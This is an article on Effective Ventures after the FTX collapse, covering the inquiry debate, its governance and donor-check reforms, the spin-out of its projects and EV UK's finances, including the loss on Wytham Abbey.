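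Halperin (2023) pointed out that Bankman-Fried's trial that autumn supported this conclusion. Three of his colleagues, who had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with the prosecution, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known about the fraud. Their testimony is fairly strong evidence, because cooperating witnesses usually have something to gain by naming other culprits.

EV commissioned the investigation to prepare for a possible lawsuit, to show the Charity Commission that it was looking for its own mistakes, and to learn whether anyone involved in wrongdoing still held an influential position. The legal fees, including those for related work, came to more than $750,000, and EV's staff also spent a great deal of time on the investigation.

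EV published the conclusion and almost nothing else. Robinson explained that further details could reveal what people had said in confidence and cause EV to lose its legal privilege. Outsiders therefore do not know exactly what EV asked the lawyers to examine. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan called the investigation narrow and said it was mainly about EV's legal exposure. Rob Bensinger, another critic, had said much the same but later thought he might have overstated it. His new understanding was that the lawyers were trying to reduce EV's legal risk but had looked at a somewhat wider range of topics, possibly including its conflict-of-interest policies.

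The secrecy was more frustrating because EV's leaders had cited the investigation when declining to answer questions. When TIME asked MacAskill in early 2023 what he had known about Bankman-Fried, he declined to answer in detail while the investigation was under way and said he looked forward to its results. Beckstead and an EV spokesperson gave the same reason.

One reader suggested that EV could have published a list of factual questions in advance and had the lawyers answer each on a fixed scale, from ruling something out with very high confidence to finding it almost certain. This would have told the public more while protecting witnesses, because the answers would have required no names or quotations. EV's lawyers might still have objected, citing privilege.

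### The early warnings and the case for a public inquiry

The people who wanted a fuller inquiry mostly accepted that EV's leaders had not known about the fraud. They wanted to know what those leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty and why they had kept supporting him.

The best-documented warnings concern Alameda, which Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the umbrella charity that became EV. TIME reported that in April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and warned that he would lie for his own gain. He refused, and the four managers left along with about half of the firm's thirty employees.

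According to the magazine's sources, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and others raised concerns with Beckstead and with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The people who gave these warnings described Bankman-Fried as untrustworthy and said he had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. In emails the magazine reviewed, one person complained that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reported, citing one unnamed person, that in 2018 the umbrella charity's trustees considered allegations about his business practices and took no action.

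Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier quarrels at the charity. Nobody who gave the warnings reported a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on this scale. But several of their complaints, such as poor accounting and a refusal to adopt normal business controls, resembled what investigators later found at FTX.

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024), published under a pseudonym, made the fullest case for an inquiry. It highlighted a *New Yorker* report about a private online group for the movement's leaders. In July 2022 a member warned the group that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation could get much worse. The warning drew little response. MacAskill told the magazine that he did not recall seeing it, and two years later no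 leader had publicly explained who had seen it or what they did about it.

The pseudonymous author also found conflicts between MacAskill's account and the press reports. MacAskill said he heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, but TIME's sources said he received warnings in the weeks before the confrontation. He recalled complaints about Bankman-Fried's management and appetite for risk, while the sources said they had also questioned his ethics. An investigator could check both points against old emails.

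Robinson was not convinced that a new investigation was worthwhile. He argued in October 2024 that, with so much already public, an investigator would need private information to learn anything useful. The people who had it faced legal and reputational risks, so they would probably cooperate only if the investigator promised to publish anonymous findings without much detail, which sceptics would not find credible. He also thought critics would distrust an investigator from inside the movement, while an outsider would struggle to understand it. He preferred to spend the money on other ways of improving the movement's culture and practices.

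Other people doubted that an inquiry would help even if it succeeded. One commenter on Kagan's post argued that rumours are a poor defence against fraud, however well people pass them on, and that the movement should study ordinary financial controls instead. Habryka replied that the movement still relied on rumours, and that a careful account of how they had failed with FTX might persuade it to find something better. Someone involved in the response to the collapse told Bensinger that many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting.

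Robinson's argument works better against a broad new inquiry than against publishing more from the old one. By the time he wrote, EV had settled with the estate and the Charity Commission had closed its case, so disclosing more carried less risk for EV. The main open questions were also fairly specific, such as what the trustees concluded in 2018 and who read the warning of July 2022, and answering them would not require a study of the whole movement.

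### The reforms to conflicts, finance and donor checks

EV made most of its reforms before the Commission reported, and Robinson stressed that none of the reforms the Commission mentioned resulted from the Commission's recommendations. New trustees now fill in forms about their investments, gifts and hospitality from third parties, and close relationships with people at EV or related organisations. The boards send annual reminders to report new conflicts. Staff must report personal relationships that affect hiring, grants or management.

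The financial reforms addressed a problem EV had faced in 2022, when projects spent grants that FTX had promised but not paid. EV set rules for when projects could spend money, required them to hold enough to cover a period of future costs, and made plans for projects that ran short. It hired more experienced finance staff, and EV US changed its auditors. By early 2024, every project that had lost FTX funding had found another source or changed its plans. That October, EV was still making further improvements its auditors had identified, including better reconciliation of its accounts.

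EV also began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. It kept a list of people whose money it would refuse, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. By October 2024, the checks had not led EV to return any gifts.

EV had previously announced a lower threshold. After American prosecutors charged Ben Delo, another cryptocurrency donor, EV promised a due diligence policy for all its donors and hired a firm to research those giving more than $20,000 a year, Semafor reported. Robinson confirmed that EV had a policy before FTX's collapse, but he did not know how much effort anyone had put into applying it.

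He also thought the new checks would probably not have exposed FTX, because that would have taken at least an expert financial audit. EV's screening tool relies mainly on legal cases and published reports of misconduct, so it is little help with someone the authorities have not yet caught. EV is now also more willing to turn down money because of doubts about a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. With Bankman-Fried, this change might have mattered more than the screening tool, but only if the trustees had believed his former colleagues and refused millions of dollars on their word.

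## The release of the projects and the closing of Effective Ventures

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to take on no new projects and to spin out each existing one into a separate legal entity with its own board. EV US's board made the same choice. Robinson announced the decision on 13 December, along with the FTX settlements that had made it possible. Effective Ventures expected the process to take one or two years, but CEA, the last project, was still part of EV in the spring of 2026.

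A reader asked Robinson whether EV itself would survive. He replied that its legal future was unclear, but that if it continued, he expected it to be minimal and to no longer sponsor multiple projects.

### Why the trustees chose to close

Most of the projects wanted to leave, and EV's leaders did not think that independence would make them much less effective. Robinson thought, for example, that GovAI and Longview gained very little from belonging to the same legal entity. The main benefit of independence was separating the projects' risks. An organisation that holds a lot of money is a tempting target for lawsuits, and the variety of EV's projects might have given more people a reason to sue.

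The projects also needed different policies. Some depended on publicity and openly used the effective altruism label, while others did little public outreach and avoided it. EV's reforms after the FTX collapse were often compromises that made different projects unhappy in different ways. The reforms also seemed unpredictable, because EV had no stated policy on risk.

Independent projects could have trustees with only one organisation to supervise. They could also avoid EV's structure of two boards and two chief executives, which slowed decisions that required both charities to agree. Robinson said that he and Lempel had disagreed remarkably little, but EV had chosen him partly for his ability to work with Lempel. The structure might have worked much worse with chief executives who did not get along.

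EV could have kept its projects and continued to reform. By late 2023 it had chief executives, more lawyers and better financial controls, and other organisations were still asking to join. Robinson thought the movement still needed fiscal sponsors, but that starting a new one would be better than repairing EV, given its complicated structure and history.

Shared liability was the strongest reason to close EV, because better policies could not have removed it. The demands on the boards' time were a weaker reason, since EV could have recruited more trustees. But recruitment had gone badly. Each board had only three members at the time of the decision, and two of EV UK's three were waiting to leave. Robinson did not list this among the reasons for closing, but it must have made keeping EV open long term less attractive.

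Splitting up EV required more trustees in total. 80,000 Hours alone recruited seven people for its new boards. These posts were probably easier to fill than EV's, because they involved one organisation and no dispute with the FTX estate.

### What the projects lost

Each departing project had to replace the payroll, accounting, legal advice and other services that EV Ops had provided. The projects could copy EV's policies, but they still needed people to apply them. Robinson acknowledged that this would be hardest for the smaller projects.

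The Centre for Effective Altruism, the largest project, had more help with leaving than most. When it announced its departure in January 2024, it expected to need 12 to 24 months to set up legal entities, hire staff, and deal with visas and intellectual property. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs EVF UK May 2024* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 towards this work. Open Philanthropy gave EV US another $990,000 at the same time, bringing the total to $1.45 million.

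CEA's own operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025. Nine EV Ops employees moved to CEA that year, so CEA kept some of the staff and experience that the projects had once shared. A project with only a few employees could not have built an operations team of that size.

### When each project left

Effective Ventures' accounts give exact dates for the four projects that left between November 2024 and April 2025. The table covers all eleven projects that EV hosted when FTX collapsed.

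| Project | Departure or closure |
|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 |
| Wytham Abbey | Closed in the year to June 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |
| Asterisk | Exact date unknown, before February 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | Exact date unknown, probably around mid-2024 |
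| EA Funds | Merged with CEA on 1 July 2025, while both were part of EV |
| CEA | Probably between April and October 2026 |

BlueDot's fund at EV UK paid out £539,487 in the year to June 2024 but only £24,443 the following year, which emptied the fund. This suggests BlueDot left around the middle of 2024. Asterisk's fund at EV UK had closed by June 2024, but the magazine belonged mainly to EV US, so the closure does not show when the magazine left.

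Giving What We Can announced that it had completed its departure from Effective Ventures on 31 August 2024, although its British charity's website gives EV UK's last day running the project as 25 August. It set up separate charities in Britain and the United States and planned another in Canada. Giving What We Can lists five trustees for the British charity, none of whom served on either EV board during or after the FTX crisis.

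### The new boards of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours took about fifteen months to leave after announcing its plans in December 2023. 80,000 Hours set up two British entities:

- 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company, runs the website, podcast, job board and individual careers advice.
- 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

The company began with five directors and the charity with three trustees. Anna Weldon sat on both boards.

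| Person | Board | Position when 80,000 Hours left EV |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief operating officer of CEA |
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director of talent and operations at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Alex Lawsen | Company | Grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, formerly a manager at 80,000 Hours |
| Joshua Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute |
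| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR, which evaluates AI systems |
| Susan Shi | Charity | General counsel of EV, about to move to CEA |
| Katie Hearsum | Charity | Chief operating officer of Longview |

The company's board was fairly independent of EV. Weldon had been an EV trustee and Lawsen had worked for 80,000 Hours when it was part of EV, but the other three directors had no stated connection. The charity's board had much closer ties to EV. Weldon was a former trustee, Shi was EV's lawyer, and Hearsum worked for a former EV project. After Shi's planned move, CEA would employ two of the three people overseeing the charity's donations and intellectual property.

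There were good reasons to choose Weldon and Shi, who knew how 80,000 Hours worked and understood the risks of a complicated legal structure. But 80,000 Hours and CEA both seek money from effective altruist donors, and their interests could conflict over funding or shared resources. Weldon and Shi would then have to recuse themselves, leaving one trustee to decide.

The departure separated the legal risks of 80,000 Hours from those of CEA, but did much less to separate their leadership. 80,000 Hours expected leaving to give it more control over its systems and staff benefits, but not to change its programmes.

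### Why CEA and EA Funds merged before leaving

CEA and EA Funds originally planned to leave EV and merge on the same day, 1 July 2025. Zachary Robinson, Caleb (who led EA Funds) and Oscar (CEA's chief of staff) announced the plan that April in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

EA Funds depended on EV more than most projects. It received and granted money in several countries under complicated rules, and its annual turnover was in the tens of millions. But it had only two full-time employees, and most of its grant-makers were part-time contractors. As an independent organisation it would have needed its own finance and legal teams, while CEA was already building such teams. CEA also wanted to raise more money for the movement and make it less dependent on Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds gave CEA an established way to do both.

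Leaving together would also have meant setting up only one group of legal entities. To prepare for the change, EV and CEA planned to stop processing new grant recommendations in June and July 2025. Anyone who applied to EA Funds after 9 May would have to wait until at least August.

Zach and Oscar reported in February 2026 that CEA's process of leaving Effective Ventures had taken longer than planned, but gave no specific cause. CEA's merger with EA Funds still went ahead on 1 July. Both already belonged to the same two charities, so they could combine their management without waiting for the new legal entities.

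The merger of CEA and EA Funds went against EV's stated aim of decentralising the movement. The two had been one project from 2017 to 2020 and had separated so that each could have a narrower focus. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that grant-makers inside CEA might favour its interests, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get funding. They promised that money given for grants would remain restricted to that purpose and would not pay for CEA's operations.

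That promise protects donors' money, but it does not prevent a grant-maker from being biased against CEA's competitors. CEA and EA Funds will also share liability for each other's conduct, which was one of the main problems with EV. The trade was probably still worthwhile for EA Funds, because a grant-maker of its size with two full-time employees could easily have repeated EV's mistakes.

By February 2026 CEA was the only project left at EV, and a reader asked why it should still leave. CEA replied that it wanted a structure designed for one independent organisation, and that its new entities would need only one chief executive, where EV required two. This would also end Robinson's double role. New entities would also not automatically inherit any claims arising from EV's past, an advantage CEA did not mention. At the time, CEA hoped to leave by the middle of 2026.

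### Where EV UK's money went

EV UK's funds changed little in the first year after the FTX settlement but fell sharply in the second, when most of the dated departures took place. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a copy of the charity register, lists these totals:

| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Funds at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £62.0 million | £58.3 million | £46.9 million |
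| 2024 | £31.7 million | £35.3 million | £43.3 million |
| 2025 | £12.1 million | £37.5 million | £17.8 million |

About £8.6 million of the £25.5 million fall in the last year came from reducing the recorded value of Wytham Abbey. The spending figure includes this reduction, although it took no cash out of EV UK that year.

EV UK granted at least £5.2 million to projects that had left, including £4,908,020 to the new Giving What We Can charity and £305,889 to Non-Trivial. Most of the larger grant was probably money that donors had given through Giving What We Can's website for other charities, since EV UK's fund for those donations fell from £6.3 million to £64,681 during the year.

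The remaining fall of about £11.6 million occurred because EV UK spent more than it received. Some of this spending may also have been money transferred with a project. EV UK gave EV US £1.75 million, and grants attributed to 80,000 Hours rose from £47,440 to about £1.8 million. The two amounts probably overlap, though the accounts do not link them. Other spending went on salaries, grants and the usual costs of projects still part of EV for some or all of the year. Income had also fallen, probably largely because donors were giving directly to the new organisations.

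EV UK still held about £1.3 million for projects that had already left, including £994,653 for 80,000 Hours. CEA had £6.2 million and EA Funds had £4.0 million for grants. Wytham Abbey accounted for another £6 million, so EV UK's free reserves, the money available for general use, were only £62,563, up from a deficit of £1.3 million a year earlier.

As part of closing, EV UK also transferred one lease during the year and another soon afterwards, which helped reduce its future rent commitments from £3.5 million to £55,261. CEA took over running Trajan House, the movement's shared office in Oxford, in August 2025. EV UK's legal and other professional fees fell from £1.7 million to £0.5 million, probably because the FTX settlement and the Charity Commission's inquiry were over.

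### The loss on Wytham Abbey

EV UK bought Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford, in April 2022 and spent about £15.0 million on it, including improvements. By June 2025 EV UK had deducted about £0.5 million from the house's recorded value for depreciation.

In summer 2024, after the project had closed, EV UK put the house on the market at the price it had paid. Property advisers then persuaded the board to lower the price substantially. The trustees wrote off £8,593,798 in the accounts for the year to June 2025. EV UK also moved £279,816 from its general funds that year to pay the running costs of the house, which no longer hosted events. It sold the house for £6 million in November 2025.

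The trustees attributed the lower price to a fall in "market sentiment" since 2022. That may explain part of the loss, but 60 per cent is a very large decline in less than four years. EV UK probably paid too much, or spent money on things that later buyers did not value.

The write-off had little to do with the cost of spinning out projects. None of the £8.6 million went to them, and EV UK would have faced a similar loss if it had kept its other projects and sold the house. The closure may have limited its choices, however, because a charity that intends to wind down cannot easily wait many years for a better offer.

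### Whether CEA has left and EV has closed

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has probably left Effective Ventures (EV), but no public source confirms the date. In March 2026, EV's *Privacy Policy* (2026) still described EV UK and EV US as joint sponsors of CEA. In April, CEA still called itself an EV project on its website.

By 1 October, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had apparently moved to new legal entities. Its *Cookie Notice* (2026) names three new entities behind its website: Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., an American public charity, and two British companies, Centre for Effective Altruism UK and Centre for Effective Altruism Community UK. The notice does not mention EV. EV US's donation page, *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, also directs CEA's supporters to the new American charity, although it still describes CEA's departure as under way.

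eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article from 9 November, identifies Robinson as head of CEA but does not discuss CEA's legal status or EV.

Neither EV charity is known to have dissolved. EV UK was still on the charity register in May 2026, and EV US still existed in March. When EV UK's trustees signed its latest accounts in January, they expected the charity to wind down "in 2026 or beyond".

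After CEA leaves, EV UK must still settle its debts and pass its remaining assets to suitable charitable purposes before it can dissolve. Those assets include cash and restricted funds, and may include rights to book royalties. In the year to June 2025 the charity earned £14,038 from MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe the Future*, and £4,377 from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.
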